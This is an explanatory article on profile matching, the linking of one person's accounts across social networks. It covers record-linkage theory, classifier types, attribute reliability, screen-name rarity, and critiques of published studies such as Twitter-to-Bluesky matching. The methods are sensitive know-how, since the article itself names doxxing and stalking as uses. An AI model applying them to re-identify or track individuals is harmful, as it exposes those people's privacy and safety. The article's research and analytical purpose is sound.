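# Linking one person's accounts across social networks: what names, photos and friends give away

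## What does it mean to link one person's accounts, and how does a classifier do it?

Many people keep accounts on several social networks. *Matching User Accounts Across Online Social Networks* (Goga, 2014) cites a 2009 survey in which 91% of Twitter users and 82% of LinkedIn users also had a Facebook account. The networks do not publish which accounts share an owner, and often the owner does not either. Linking accounts, or profile matching, means using what two profiles show to work out whether the same person runs both. People-search sites do this to sell fuller profiles, some companies do it to help recruiters, and sales software does it so that a phone agent can see a caller's social media posts. Nobody can compare millions of profiles by eye, so a classifier does it. A classifier is a program that learns from sorted examples how to sort new ones.

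In an invented example, Nora Veldin posts on a photo-sharing network under the screen name nora_clay, gives Leeds as her city and uses a picture of a glazed bowl. A professional network has a Nora M Veldin, screen name nora.veld, also in Leeds, with no picture. Two people appear in both friend lists. Most readers would say that one woman probably owns both accounts. A classifier has to express that likelihood as a number, and do the same for every other profile that might be Nora's.

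Profile attributes are the pieces of information visible on a profile. The five that matter most here are the real name, the screen name (the handle in the profile's web address), the location, the profile photo and the friend list. In *On the Reliability of Profile Matching Across Large Online Social Networks*, Goga, Loiseau and colleagues (2015) chose these five because people need them to find one another, and because they usually stay public even when the owner has made posts and albums private.

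Two accounts form a matching pair if both are Nora's. The program compares her profile on the first network with a set of profiles on the second, called the candidate set. For each attribute, it computes a similarity score, a number for how alike the two values are, and then combines the scores into a probability that the pair matches. If the probability is above a chosen threshold, the program declares a match. It makes a false match when it joins the profiles of two different people.

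Precision and recall measure how well a classifier links accounts. Suppose 200 people have accounts on both networks, and the classifier declares 100 matches, of which 90 are right. Its precision, the share of declared matches that are correct, is 90%. Its recall, the share of true matching pairs that it found, is 90 out of 200, or 45%. Calculating either figure requires ground truth, meaning pairs of accounts that researchers already know belong to one person. Ground truth is scarce. Some researchers find people who list their other accounts publicly, some have used features that let members look up friends by email address, and some check pairs by hand.

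### Three tasks that go by the same name

Nora uses her own name on both networks. Linking her accounts brings together information about her pottery, her employer and her friends, but it doesn't reveal a secret identity. Most of the early research deals with this task of matching one named account to another.

A pseudonymous account is one kept under a lasting name that is not the owner's. Linking it to the owner's real identity is called re-identification. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), a study of re-identification with large language models, distinguishes two directions. Someone may start from the account and look for its owner, as in doxxing, the exposure of a person's identity against their will. Or someone may start from a known person and look for the account that person is hiding, as a stalker might.

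The remaining task is to link one pseudonym to another. Neither account shows a name, and the link alone does not supply one. But if a person's forum account mentions a profession and their review account mentions a street, the two details together narrow down who they are more than either does alone. Lermen and colleagues describe the typical threat as an adversary who consolidates someone's activity.

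The difficulty of all three tasks depends heavily on two quantities that are independent of the classifier. The first is the number of candidates. If there are two and one is right, a random guess succeeds half the time, but picking the right one out of 10,000 takes far stronger evidence. The second is the probability that a match exists at all. If Nora has no account on the second network, every candidate is wrong, so a usable system must be able to return no match.

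### From birth records to friend lists

Statisticians call the underlying problem record linkage. It arises whenever two databases describe the same people but share no identification number. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) traces the foundations of record linkage to the 1940s and 1950s. In 1959, Howard Newcombe and colleagues described linking birth records to marriage records. Later uses include removing duplicates from the US census and counting the dead of El Salvador's civil war from overlapping lists of victims.

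In 1969 Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter gave the field its mathematics. Compare two records field by field and note the pattern of agreements and disagreements. Then compute a likelihood ratio:

R = P(pattern | same person) ÷ P(pattern | different people)

If 95% of pairs of records belonging to one person agree on the year of birth, and 2% of pairs belonging to different people agree on it by chance, then agreement has a ratio of 47.5 and is decent evidence for a link. Agreement on sex has a ratio of about 2 and is hardly evidence. Fellegi and Sunter sorted pairs into links, non-links and possible links, which a clerk would review. *A Primer on the Data Cleaning Pipeline* (2023) notes that their method is optimal under statistical decision theory. Many later profile matchers dropped the "possible link" class and sort pairs only into links and non-links.

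The first systems for linking accounts across social networks were meant to help people find or gather their friends online. Motoyama and Varghese (2009), in *I seek you*, wanted to help new members find old acquaintances. Importing an email address book does not find a friend whose address one has lost, and searching by age or hometown returns many possible profiles. Vosecky, Hong and Shen (2009), in *User identification across multiple social networks*, wanted to gather a user's friends from several sites in one place. Their method, which later ones resemble, compares two profiles field by field and then combines the similarity scores into one overall score, using a list of weights. They tested it on fewer than 3,000 users of Facebook and the German-language network StudiVZ, only fifty of whom were on both, and it was right about 83% of the time.

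Jain, Kumaraguru and Joshi (2013), in *@I seek 'fb.me'*, split the job into identity search, which produces the candidate set, and identity matching, which scores and ranks it. They argued that researchers had worked on matching and neglected search. Among 543 Twitter users who had publicly listed their accounts on other networks, the usual search by profile attributes led to the right Facebook account for 27.4%. Adding searches based on posts, on friends and on links that users had published themselves raised this to 39%. Of the 63 additional people found, 56 were found through the link field in their own profiles. The search through posts found three people in total, and the search through friends found one.

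Peled, Fire and colleagues ran a more thorough experiment in the same period. For *Matching Entities Across Online Social Networks* (2014), they collected 16,561 profiles from Facebook and 15,430 from Xing, a professional network popular in German-speaking countries. In 464 cases, the full name on one network contained the full name on the other. They checked all 464 by hand and found that only 158 belonged to one person, while the other 306, about two thirds, were namesakes.

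They then trained classifiers for three situations that roughly follow the tasks above, and measured each by its AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random matching pair higher than a random non-matching pair. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With all features, the best AUC was 0.982. When the test contained only pairs whose names sounded alike, as in a search for a person by name, it was 0.88. When they removed all the name features, to imitate a hidden account under a pseudonym, it was 0.86.

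The first of these numbers makes the method look better than it is. Every matching pair was included in the data because its names were nearly identical, while most of the non-matching pairs were drawn at random, so the name features were almost certain to separate them. The third comes from a test that only approximates identifying people who hide behind pseudonyms. The people in it used their own names and filled in employers and schools as usual, and someone who takes a pseudonym to hide would presumably be more careful with those details. Peled and colleagues also report an accuracy of 95.9% on the first task, although none of their six algorithms found more than 72% of the matching pairs. Both figures are possible because there were at least five non-matching pairs for every match, so a program that always answered "no" would be right at least 83% of the time. Precision and recall are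 therefore more informative than accuracy.

### What happens between two profiles and a verdict

The program first has to avoid most of the comparisons, because two networks with a million members each make a trillion possible pairs. Record linkage does this by blocking, which means sorting the records into groups by something quick to check, such as sex and year of birth, and comparing only within each group. Binette and Steorts point out that records in different groups automatically count as non-matches, so the simplest kind of blocking assumes that the chosen fields contain no errors. Profiles are usually grouped by name. Nora's candidate set would hold the accounts named Nora Veldin or N. Veldin and a few named Nora Velden. If she calls herself Kiln Hare on the second network, her account won't be in the set, and the classifier can't match it.

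Next, the program turns each candidate's attributes into similarity scores against Nora's. Jaro similarity, a standard string measure that counts shared letters in roughly the same positions, gives 0.95 for the two real names and 0.70 for the two screen names. The cities are the same, so that score is 1. The score for friends can simply be a count. Goga and colleagues used five scores, one per attribute, and Peled and colleagues used 27, ten of them about the name alone. The classifiers of this period work only from the scores, so they treat a 0.95 between two Veldins the same as a 0.95 between two Smiths unless someone adds a score for how common the name is, as Peled and colleagues did.

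Nora's second profile has no photo, so the classifier can't compare her photos. Missing values like this are normal. Some classifiers leave the attribute out, while others need a number for every attribute. Goga and colleagues got good results with two classifiers of this second kind by filling in −1, a value outside the usual range of scores. The classifier can then learn to treat a missing photo differently from a photo that doesn't match. A person may use different photos to look different on each network, but leave a photo out only because they didn't bother to add one.

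Before the classifier can assess Nora's accounts, it has to learn from pairs of profiles that researchers already know do or don't belong to the same person. Goga and colleagues started with 850 matching pairs of Twitter and Facebook profiles. Pairing each of those Twitter profiles with each of the Facebook profiles gives 722,500 combinations, all but 850 of them wrong. A classifier trained on all of these could do very well by never declaring a match, so the researchers sampled just 850 of the wrong pairs for training. They held back 30% of the data for testing.

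One pitfall at this stage is testing the classifier on people who were also in its training data. This can happen because one profile can appear in many pairs, some of which may land in the training data and others in the test data. To prevent this, Peled and colleagues divided the users into ten groups, removed pairs that spanned two groups, and tested on each group after training on the other nine.

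The second trap is the choice of non-matching pairs. A stranger picked at random almost never shares Nora's name, so a classifier trained only on such pairs will treat a similar name as a sign of the same person and fail to tell Nora from a namesake. For this reason, Goga and colleagues later added 850 non-matching pairs with similar names to the training data.

What the classifier has learned is, in the simplest case, a set of weights. Here is an invented set for a logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted scores and converts the sum to a probability:

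log-odds = −9 + 5 × name + 2 × screen name + 1 × same city + 3 × photo + 1.5 × number of common friends

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds that the pair matches. A pair with nothing in common starts at −9, which is odds of about 1 to 8,100. For simplicity, a missing photo scores 0 here, the same as a photo that differs.

| Attribute | Score for the two Noras | Weight | Contribution |
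|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | −9.00 |
| Real name | 0.95 | 5 | +4.75 |
| Screen name | 0.70 | 2 | +1.40 |
| Same city | 1 | 1 | +1.00 |
| Profile photo | 0 | 3 | 0.00 |
| Common friends | 2 | 1.5 | +3.00 |
| Log-odds | | | +1.15 |

The probability is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1.15), or 0.76. Without the two common friends, the log-odds drop to −1.85 and the probability to 0.14, so the near-identical name, similar screen name and shared city are not enough to make a match likely. If both profiles showed the same bowl and had the two common friends, the probability would be 0.98.

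The last step is to apply a threshold. At 0.5 the program classifies the two Noras as one person, but at 0.9 it does not. Raising the threshold generally removes false matches but also loses true ones, so precision tends to go up as recall goes down. The right setting depends on the use. A sociologist estimating how many people have moved between networks can accept a few wrong pairs, but an employer checking an applicant should not.

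A classifier that applies a threshold to each pair separately can also match three different accounts to Nora. If people have at most one account on the second network, ranking the candidates and considering only the top one makes more sense. Jain and colleagues also ranked their candidates, but had a person make the final choice from the list.

### Weighing clues one by one or together

The weighted sum is one of several ways to combine the scores. Goga and colleagues compared four common types of classifier. The most important difference among them is whether the effect of one attribute can depend on another.

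Naive Bayes is the classifier closest to the Fellegi–Sunter ratio. For each attribute, it learns how often a given score occurs among matching pairs and how often among non-matching ones, then multiplies the ratios. It is called "naive" because it assumes that the attributes are independent of one another within each class, and the multiplication is valid only if they are. That assumption fails for Nora. Both her screen names contain "nora" because her name is Nora, so the method counts some of the same evidence twice. Its advantage is that it can still score a pair when an attribute is missing, by skipping that ratio and multiplying the rest.

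Logistic regression fits all its weights at once, which removes some of the double counting. If screen names add little once the real name is known, their weight comes out small. But the formula is still a sum, so a common friend adds 1.5 to the log-odds whether or not the names agree. This can produce false matches. Suppose Nora and a colleague at the studio have unlike names (0.40) and unlike screen names (0.40), but both live in Leeds and have six friends in common. The weights above give log-odds of 3.8, or a probability of 0.98 that Nora and her colleague are the same person.

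A decision tree avoids this by applying tests in sequence, with each result determining the next test. For example, it can first check whether the name score is above 0.9. If it isn't, the tree rejects the pair without checking friends. If it is, the tree checks whether the accounts have at least two friends in common. Shared friends then count only when the names are similar, where they help to tell one Nora Veldin from another.

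A support vector machine (SVM) gets a similar effect by treating each pair of profiles as a point in a space with one dimension per attribute. It fits the boundary that separates matching from non-matching points by the widest margin. In the common non-linear form, this boundary can curve, so the number of friends needed for a match varies with how close the names are. The raw output is a distance from the boundary, which a further step converts to a probability.

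The choice of classifier makes little difference on an easy test. In Goga and colleagues' experiment with randomly sampled profiles, Naive Bayes, the decision tree and the SVM each found more than 90% of the matching pairs at 95% precision, and logistic regression found 85%. Peled and colleagues' six algorithms, mostly of more elaborate types, also performed similarly on their general task, with AUCs between 0.972 and 0.982. The choice matters more when the candidate set includes many people with the same name, as it does on a real network. Naive Bayes then relies mainly on the name, which these candidates share, while the SVM can still use the other attributes to tell them apart.

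Another remedy, developed in Goga's thesis, is to use two classifiers in sequence, trained on different data. The first discards profiles that clearly belong to other people. The second is trained only on profiles that resemble the target, so that it can tell them apart.

### Finding Twitter's academics on Bluesky

In *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, first released in 2025, Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2026) looked for 276,431 academics from Twitter (now X) on Bluesky, a newer rival. They searched all 16.7 million accounts that existed on Bluesky in December 2024.

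They asked whether people move to a new network because their contacts have moved. To answer this, they needed to know who followed whom on Twitter and the day each of those people joined Bluesky, and no single network holds both facts. Earlier studies of such migrations had mostly relied on small samples or on people who announced that they were moving, who may well differ from those who leave without saying so. Looking for identical screen names would not have been enough, since only 53% of the academics they eventually matched used the same one on both networks.

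Comparing every academic with every Bluesky account would have required about five trillion comparisons, so the researchers built three indexes of Bluesky that could each return likely candidates without going through the whole list. Two indexes compared spelling. They cut the profile name or the screen name into fragments of two or three letters and retrieved accounts that shared many of them. The third compared meaning, using a language model to convert the name and self-description into a long list of numbers that was similar for texts with similar content. Each index contributed ten candidates, so an academic had at most thirty.

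For 287 known pairs, the candidates included the right account 87% of the time. The index of profile names alone found it 77% of the time, compared with 52% for screen names and 38% for meaning.

For ground truth, the researchers drew 1,500 Twitter profiles at random, because picking promising ones would have filled the sample with easy cases. People with graduate degrees who knew both networks then searched Bluesky by hand for each profile and found 267 matching pairs. The researchers added 801 non-matching pairs, three for each match, which they chose to be hard to tell from real matches.

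The classifier was DistilBERT, a compact language model that takes text directly, whereas the older classifiers take a handful of similarity scores. The researchers trained it on 60% of the labelled data, tuned it on 20% and tested it on the remaining 20%, keeping all of each user's pairs in the same part.

In the test, 97% of the pairs the classifier declared matches were true matches (its precision), and it found 93% of all true matches (its recall). The paper reports an overall macro-F1 of 0.96. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. "Macro" means the researchers computed F1 separately for matches and non-matches, then averaged the two.

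This result is strong, but the test had only 163 pairs, 57 of them matching, so a single missed match moves the recall by almost two percentage points. The test also had only about two non-matching pairs for each match, whereas in actual use an academic could have thirty candidates with at most one correct, and most academics had no correct candidate. The 93% applies only to pairs that reach the classifier. The indexes had already missed 13% of the true pairs, so the whole system probably finds about four in five.

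As a rough check on the total, the hand search found a Bluesky account for 17.8% of the random sample, and the automatic system found one for 18% of all the academics. That is reassuring, but a system that misses a fifth of the true pairs should have found a lower share. Either it also found accounts that the human searchers had overlooked, or some of its matches are false. We can't tell which from the published figures.

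Quelle and colleagues used the linked accounts to show that peers influenced academics' moves to Bluesky, but only briefly. An academic's chance of joining roughly doubled within a day of a contact's move and was close to normal again within a week. The study went through ethics review at the London School of Economics, and the researchers do not publish the raw data that would identify individual users.

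They picked academics partly because academics are easy to link. Academics depend on a stable public identity tied to their employer, and they tend to use the same one across networks. People with less reason to be recognisable will be harder to link by the same method.

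## What makes a profile attribute useful for matching?

Some attributes help much more than others to link accounts. Goga and colleagues built a framework for rating attributes on four properties: availability, consistency, discriminability and non-impersonability.

### Four properties

A date of birth isn't among the five attributes they studied, but it makes a convenient example.

Availability is the probability that both of a person's profiles show the attribute:

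A = P(both profiles show it | same person)

The vertical bar means "given that". If half of all people with two accounts show their date of birth on both, its availability is 0.5. An attribute that few people show can't link many accounts, however revealing it is.

Consistency is the probability that the two values are alike when both profiles show them:

C = P(similarity score > threshold | same person, both profiles show it)

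Dates of birth are likely to match across a person's profiles because they never change. Cities are less likely to match, because someone who moves may update only one profile. The level of agreement also depends on the threshold, since a rule that accepts any two dates in the same year will find more matches than one that requires the exact day.

Discriminability is the probability that nobody else's profile comes close enough to pass the threshold:

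D = P(no other person's score > threshold | nobody is impersonating the owner)

In a village school, a date of birth usually picks out one pupil. In a large city it picks out dozens of people.

Non-impersonability is the probability that a fake profile fails to copy the attribute:

nI = P(no impersonator's score > threshold)

Anyone who knows Nora's date of birth can type it into a fake profile. In her thesis, Goga rates real names, locations and photos as similarly easy to copy. Screen names are harder, because a network gives each one out only once, and friend lists are hardest, because the impersonator has to get Nora's friends to accept friend requests. The limit on screen names protects Nora only partly, because if she has never joined the second network, anyone can take nora_clay there.

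An impersonator's profile looks much like any other profile with the same details, so Goga and colleagues could not measure the last two properties separately. They instead measured effective discriminability, the chance that no one else's profile, including an impersonator's, passes the threshold. Among 1.4 million random Twitter profiles, they found 18,662, a little over 1%, with a near-double elsewhere on Twitter, and some of those doubles may be second accounts belonging to the same person. If 1% of people have an impersonator who copies an attribute perfectly, effective discriminability is on average only 1% lower than discriminability. Impersonation matters far more for the person impersonated, because a fake copied from her profile can resemble it more closely than her own account on the other network does.

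### What one attribute can achieve alone

Suppose a classifier looks at one attribute and declares a match whenever the score passes the threshold. Goga and colleagues prove that

recall = consistency × availability

The classifier gives a missing value a score of zero, so it finds a matching pair only when both profiles show the attribute and the values are alike. If 50 out of 100 people show their date of birth on both networks, and 48 of those 50 give the same date on both, the classifier finds 48 of the 100 matching pairs. Its recall is therefore 0.96 × 0.5, or 48%.

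If each person has at most one matching profile, there is also a ceiling on precision:

precision ≤ recall ÷ (recall + 1 − effective discriminability)

If 30 of the 100 people share their date of birth with somebody else on the second network, effective discriminability is 70%, and the classifier makes at least 30 false matches alongside its 48 correct ones. Its precision is then at most 48 out of 78, or 62%. It may be lower because the formula counts only one false match per person, even for someone who shares a date of birth with five strangers. People with no account on the second network lower precision further, since they can only add false matches.

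Of the four properties, only discriminability gets worse as the network grows, because each new member might match Nora by coincidence. Availability and consistency depend only on her own two profiles, and non-impersonability depends only on fakes made to resemble her. If a stranger's profile has a 1 in 25,000 chance of showing her date of birth, the probability that none of n strangers shows it is (1 − 1/25,000)^n. This is 96% in a network of 1,000 people and 37% in a network of 25,000. In a network of a million it is practically zero, because about 40 strangers would show the same date.

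At that size the ceiling is also far too high. It allows for only one false match per person, so it can't fall below 32% in this example. With 40 false matches for every 0.48 correct ones, the actual precision would be about 1%.

### Ground truth from email addresses

To measure how useful real attributes are, Goga and colleagues took their ground truth from "Friend Finder", the email lookup that many networks offered. If one address led to a profile on each of two networks, the same person presumably owned both. They had a list of about 10 million addresses, which other colleagues had collected for a spam study from a machine that a botnet was using to send spam. Spammers target users indiscriminately, so the list should be fairly representative. By then several networks had limited such lookups, and the pairs involving Facebook or LinkedIn came from colleagues who had used the same technique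 earlier.

This produced 4,182 pairs between Twitter and Facebook and 2,561 between LinkedIn and Facebook. The Twitter profiles resembled randomly chosen ones in age, number of followers and number of tweets.

Many earlier studies relied on people who list their own accounts publicly, and those people are unusually easy to match. Goga compared people who had listed their accounts on Google+ with people found by email. In the Google+ group, 96% showed a photo on Twitter, compared with 69% in the email group. Screen names on Twitter and Facebook matched in 60% of cases in the Google+ group and 40% in the email group.

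The email method can't find people who register their second account under a different address, as someone hiding an account probably would. The results therefore cover only people who used the same address for both accounts.

### Five attributes on Facebook and Twitter

The researchers also had to decide how similar two values must be to count as alike. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to judge the attributes of 100 matching and 100 non-matching pairs of profiles. They then set each threshold so that it accepted more than 90% of the values that the workers considered consistent and less than 10% of the others. They chose the threshold for friends themselves, requiring at least two in common. A friend counted as common if their real name or screen name appeared in both friend lists.

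| Attribute | Both profiles show it | Shown and alike | Alike when shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real name | 100% | 77% | 77% |
| Screen name | 100% | 38% | 38% |
| Profile photo | 69% | 8% | 12% |
| Friend list | 43% | 34% | 79% |
| Location | 30% | 23% | 77% |

The share "shown and alike" is the recall of a classifier that uses only that attribute. Dividing it by the share of people who show the attribute gives the consistency in the last column. For some other pairs of networks, the published figures fit this calculation less closely, which suggests that availability and agreement were measured on slightly different samples of profiles.

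When people show their friends or location on both networks, these match about as often as real names do. However, both attributes have low recall because most people omit or hide them on at least one network. Most people have a photo on both profiles, but only 12% of those people use the same one. Everyone has a screen name, but most people's two screen names are not similar.

For 7% of people, none of the five attributes was consistent between Facebook and Twitter. A classifier that uses only these attributes has almost nothing to link them by, so its recall can't be expected to exceed 93%. Goga and colleagues think these people are probably presenting different personas. Some may well be, but blank fields and ordinary inconsistency could also produce a group of about this size. If people differed on each attribute independently, the share who differed on all five would be 0.23 × 0.62 ×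 0.92 × 0.66 × 0.77, which is also 7%.

How useful an attribute is depends heavily on which two networks are being matched. Between Facebook and LinkedIn, real names match for 97% of people and screen names for 71%, probably because people expect to appear under their own names on both. But LinkedIn showed no friend lists, so a classifier can't count common friends there. Only 30% of members of Flickr, a photo-sharing site, gave a real name, so real names alone could link at most 25% of the pairs between Twitter and Flickr.

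### Why a real name is not enough

With full availability and 77% consistency, real names look like the obvious choice, and in a small sample of Facebook profiles they also separated people well. The most similar wrong name there typically scored around 0.75, while many matching pairs scored close to 1. Goga and colleagues then used Facebook's own search to look for each Twitter user's name across the whole network. For 60% of the Twitter users, somebody else on Facebook had exactly the same name. The ceiling on precision is therefore

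0.77 ÷ (0.77 + 0.60) = 56%

For every 100 Twitter users, a classifier that used only real names would find 77 correct profiles and at least 60 wrong ones. The number of wrong profiles would be higher in practice, because the threshold also accepts similar names and because many people share common names. The researchers' searches for the same or similar names returned an average of 320 Facebook profiles per Twitter user. If just ten wrong profiles per user passed the threshold, precision would be about 7%.

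Screen names are rarer but not unique to one person across networks. For 25% of the Twitter users, a stranger on Facebook had exactly the same screen name. This puts the ceiling at 60%, with half the recall of real names.

Facebook's search worked only by name, so there are no equivalent figures for the other three attributes. Location did badly even in the small sample, because some strangers in it lived in the same place. Few pairs of strangers had many friends in common, or photos as alike as two copies of one picture.

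None of the five attributes has all four properties, but Goga points out that each property belongs to at least one attribute. This is a reason to combine them. Real names are available for nearly everyone but can't distinguish people who share a name. Common friends can, but only for the 43% of people who show a friend list on both networks. Even with all five attributes, the researchers' best classifier found less than a third of the matching pairs at 95% precision on a realistic test.

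### Are people more consistent now?

These measurements describe social networks as they were around 2014. Newer studies each cover one or two attributes, mostly among people who left Twitter for a rival platform.

In the autumn of 2022, Bin Zia, He and colleagues tracked 136,009 people who had accounts on both Twitter and Mastodon, a network of independently run servers (*Flocking to Mastodon*, 2023). Of these people, 72% used the same screen name on both, nearly twice the 38% for Facebook and Twitter. But the method inflates the 72% figure. Everyone in the sample had publicly announced their Mastodon account, and if the announcement was in a tweet and not in the profile, the researchers counted it only when the two screen names were identical.

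Among the academics whom Quelle and colleagues matched between Twitter and Bluesky, the share was 53%. Their 287 known pairs also allow a rough comparison: when each index could return 100 candidates, the index of profile names included the right account for 87% of the pairs and the index of screen names for 55%. Most of the missed accounts must have had quite different names, so these figures roughly measure consistency. Both are higher than in 2014, and names are again much more consistent than screen names. But the figures don't show that people in general have become more consistent, because academics are not typical users and people searching by hand for an academic's other account are likely to start from the name.

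Other researchers assume that people keep the same username across networks, without measuring how often they do. Radivojevic, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *Reputation Transfer in the Twitter Diaspora*, started from 114,000 Twitter usernames, found 9,544 of them on Mastodon, Threads or Truth Social, and treated each match as the same person's account. They acknowledge that this misses people who picked another username for privacy or because theirs was taken. It can also produce false matches, since the sample may include the account of whoever took the username.

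In *Drivers of social influence in the Twitter migration to Mastodon*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2023) compared the friend lists of about 75,000 people who had moved from Twitter to Mastodon, and found that roughly 30% of the links among them on Twitter also existed on Mastodon. This is a share of links, so it can't be compared directly with the 79% of people who had two friends in common on Facebook and Twitter. Still, two common friends is a small number to require. In Bin Zia and colleagues' sample, the median person followed 787 accounts on Twitter, and on average about 6% of the accounts a person followed had also moved, which leaves dozens of possible common friends.

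A person's photos rarely match across networks, evidently because people choose a picture to suit each one. In *Wearing Many (Social) Hats* (2017), Zhong, Chang and colleagues collected the linked profiles of 116,998 people who used About.me, a site for personal web pages. About 90% of the LinkedIn photos were portraits of one person, compared with fewer than 60% on Facebook and Instagram. Sunglasses appeared in 2% of the LinkedIn portraits and 7% of the Facebook ones. People also adapt their self-descriptions. *#mytweet via Instagram* (2015) compared 190 people's descriptions across networks and found that most people's descriptions had very few words in common.

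Treves, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2025), in *VIKI*, used a language model to score personality from the posts of about 1,200 GitHub users who had listed their accounts on X or LinkedIn. For 78% of users, at least one of five traits differed between networks by a point or more on a five-point scale. Much of that 78% may be noise, because the model was wrong by an average of 0.7 to 1.1 points per trait on people whose scores were already known. Only 147 of the users had LinkedIn posts to compare. A change of tone also doesn't have to make profiles harder to match, since these users had published the links between their accounts themselves.

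## How much do real names and screen names give away?

Almost every profile shows a real name or a screen name, so most attempts to link accounts start there. Two names are stronger evidence that the accounts belong to one person when the names are more alike and when fewer other people could have chosen them.

### Measuring how alike two names are

Edit distance, also known as Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one string into another. Turning "Nora Veldin" into "Nora M Veldin" takes two insertions, the M and a space, so the distance is 2. Turning nora_clay into nora.veld takes five replacements, so the distance is 5.

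Two changes matter more in a short name than in a long one, so programs often adjust for length:

normalised similarity = 1 − edit distance ÷ length of the longer string

This gives 0.85 for Nora's two real names and 0.44 for her two screen names.

In Jaro similarity, which Goga and colleagues used for both kinds of name, a character counts as shared if the other string has the same one at roughly the same position. "Roughly" means within half the length of the longer string, rounded down, minus one. For strings of a and b characters that share m:

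Jaro similarity = (m/a + m/b + (m − t)/m) ÷ 3

Here t is half the number of shared characters that come in a different order. Nora's screen names have nine characters each and share n, o, r, a and l in the same order. The similarity is therefore (5/9 + 5/9 + 1) ÷ 3, or 0.70.

Neither edit distance nor Jaro similarity takes account of how common a string is. *How Unique and Traceable are Usernames?* (Perito, Castelluccia and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the problem with two pairs of screen names. The edit distance is 1 between alice and malice, and also between vonneumann and jvonneumann. But alice is a popular first name and malice is an ordinary word, so two strangers could easily have picked them. Few people would pick vonneumann, and the added j looks like an initial, so the second pair is more likely to belong to one person. Jaro similarity is 0.94 for the first pair and 0.97 for the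 second, and the small difference arises only because the second pair is longer.

### How rare is a screen name?

Perito and colleagues wanted to estimate, from the screen name alone, how likely it is that two accounts with the same screen name belong to the same person. For that they needed P(u), the probability that a random person would choose the screen name u. Counting how often u occurs in a list doesn't work well, because this gives no estimate for a screen name that isn't in the list.

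They used a Markov chain, a model that predicts each character from the few before it. After "sara", for example, the next character is quite likely to be h. They trained the model on about 10 million screen names, 3.5 million from Google profiles and 6.5 million from eBay. It worked with runs of five characters:

P(fifth character | previous four) = count of all five together ÷ count of the first four

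Multiplying these probabilities along the whole screen name gives P(u), the probability of that name, even if nobody in the training data had chosen it. When the researchers estimated the probability of a screen name that was in the training data, they left that name out of the counts.

They expressed the result as surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ P(u)

Surprisal is measured in bits. A screen name that one person in 1,024 would choose has a surprisal of 10 bits, and a name half as common has 11.

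To get from rarity to ownership, suppose Nora uses u on one network, and the account called u on another network could belong to any of W people. Nora is one of them. Each of the other W − 1 people would choose u with probability P(u), so the expected number of people who would use it is (W − 1)P(u) + 1. If all of them are equally likely to own the second account, the probability that it is Nora's is

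P(same owner) = 1 ÷ ((W − 1)P(u) + 1)

For a billion people, the formula gives these values:

| Surprisal | Other people expected to choose the name | Probability of the same owner |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 954 | 0.1% |
| 30 bits | 0.93 | 52% |
| 35 bits | 0.03 | 97% |
| 40 bits | 0.001 | 99.9% |

As a rule of thumb, Perito and colleagues treat a screen name as identifying one person if its surprisal is greater than log₂ W, which is about 30 bits for a billion people. But by their formula, a 30-bit name has only an even chance of identifying the right person, because about one other person is expected to choose the same name. A cut-off of 35 bits would be much safer.

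The researchers measured surprisal on five lists of screen names: the two from Google and eBay, one from MySpace, one from Finnish web forums and one from their own research centre. The share of names below 30 bits ranged from under 5% to 25% across the lists. The researchers concluded that screen names could uniquely identify the vast majority of users among a billion people. That conclusion is too strong for names just above 30 bits, but many were well above it. The average on both Google and eBay was over 35 bits, and almost 75% of names at the research centre exceeded 40 bits.

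The formula also assumes that Nora always reuses her screen name. If people reuse theirs only half the time, each 1 in the formula becomes 0.5. The probability then drops from 52% to 35% for a name with 30 bits, but it hardly changes for a rarer name with 35 bits, going from 97% to 94%.

### Why a quarter of users still have a double

Screen names have an average surprisal of over 35 bits. At 35 bits, only about 0.03 people in a billion would be expected to choose the same screen name as a given person. This seems to contradict Goga and colleagues' finding that one Twitter user in four shares a screen name with a stranger on Facebook.

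Screen names vary widely around the average. At 25 bits, we would expect about 30 other people in a billion to choose the same name, so a stranger on a network as large as Facebook probably has it. If up to a quarter of screen names are below 30 bits, we should expect roughly a quarter of users to share theirs with someone else, even if most screen names are nearly unique.

The Markov chain probably also underestimates how often people choose the same name, because it uses only the four previous characters, whereas people choose whole words and names. Perito and colleagues found that 70% of screen names among 2.6 million Google users contained the person's first name or surname, and about 30% consisted of both with no digits. Google suggested screen names based on people's real names, so the habit may be less common elsewhere. Where people do follow it, two women called Nora Veldin may both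 try to register noraveldin, however improbable that sequence of letters is. The research centre's list had the highest surprisal of the five because staff had to use their first name and surname, yet anyone with the same real name could produce the same screen name by following that rule.

Goga and colleagues say that when a Twitter account and a Facebook account have the same screen name, they belong to different people 20% of the time, but their other figures suggest a higher rate. Out of every 100 Twitter users, 25 had the same screen name as a stranger on Facebook, and at most 38 used the same screen name on their own Facebook account. That would mean at least 25 in 63 pairs with the same screen name, or about 40%, belong to different people.

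Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *What's in a Name?*, got a similar result on 53 travel forums. They randomly picked 122 pairs of accounts with identical screen names and had an assessor read the profiles and posts. The assessor judged that 57 pairs belonged to one person and 44 to different people, and could not decide about 21. Of the pairs with a verdict, only 56% were judged to belong to the same person.

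Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of rarity directly on Yahoo! Answers, a question-and-answer site where several accounts could have the same screen name. For about 300,000 screen names, they counted the accounts using each one. To measure a name's rarity, they split it into likely words, so that pennystar88 became penny, star and 88, and estimated the probability of that sequence from text on the web. The rarest names usually had a single user, and common ones like "tank" usually had several.

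They then used rarity to train a classifier without labelling any pairs by hand. From the 325,139 pairs of forum accounts with identical screen names, they took the 1% with the rarest names as examples of one person and the 1% with the most common names as examples of different people. The classifier compared pictures, locations, signatures, writing habits and the other users in each account's discussions. It classified 73% of the labelled pairs correctly, and adding the rarity of the screen name raised this to 92%.

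The method would probably do worse in practice. The test had only 101 pairs and left out the 21 that the assessor couldn't decide on, which were probably the hardest. When the researchers ran the method on all 325,139 pairs, it linked only 21% of them, whereas 56% of the pairs in the labelled sample belonged to one person. Either the method misses many real matches or the sample had an unusually high share of them. Still, an improvement of almost 20 percentage points is strong evidence that a shared screen name should count for more when it is rare.

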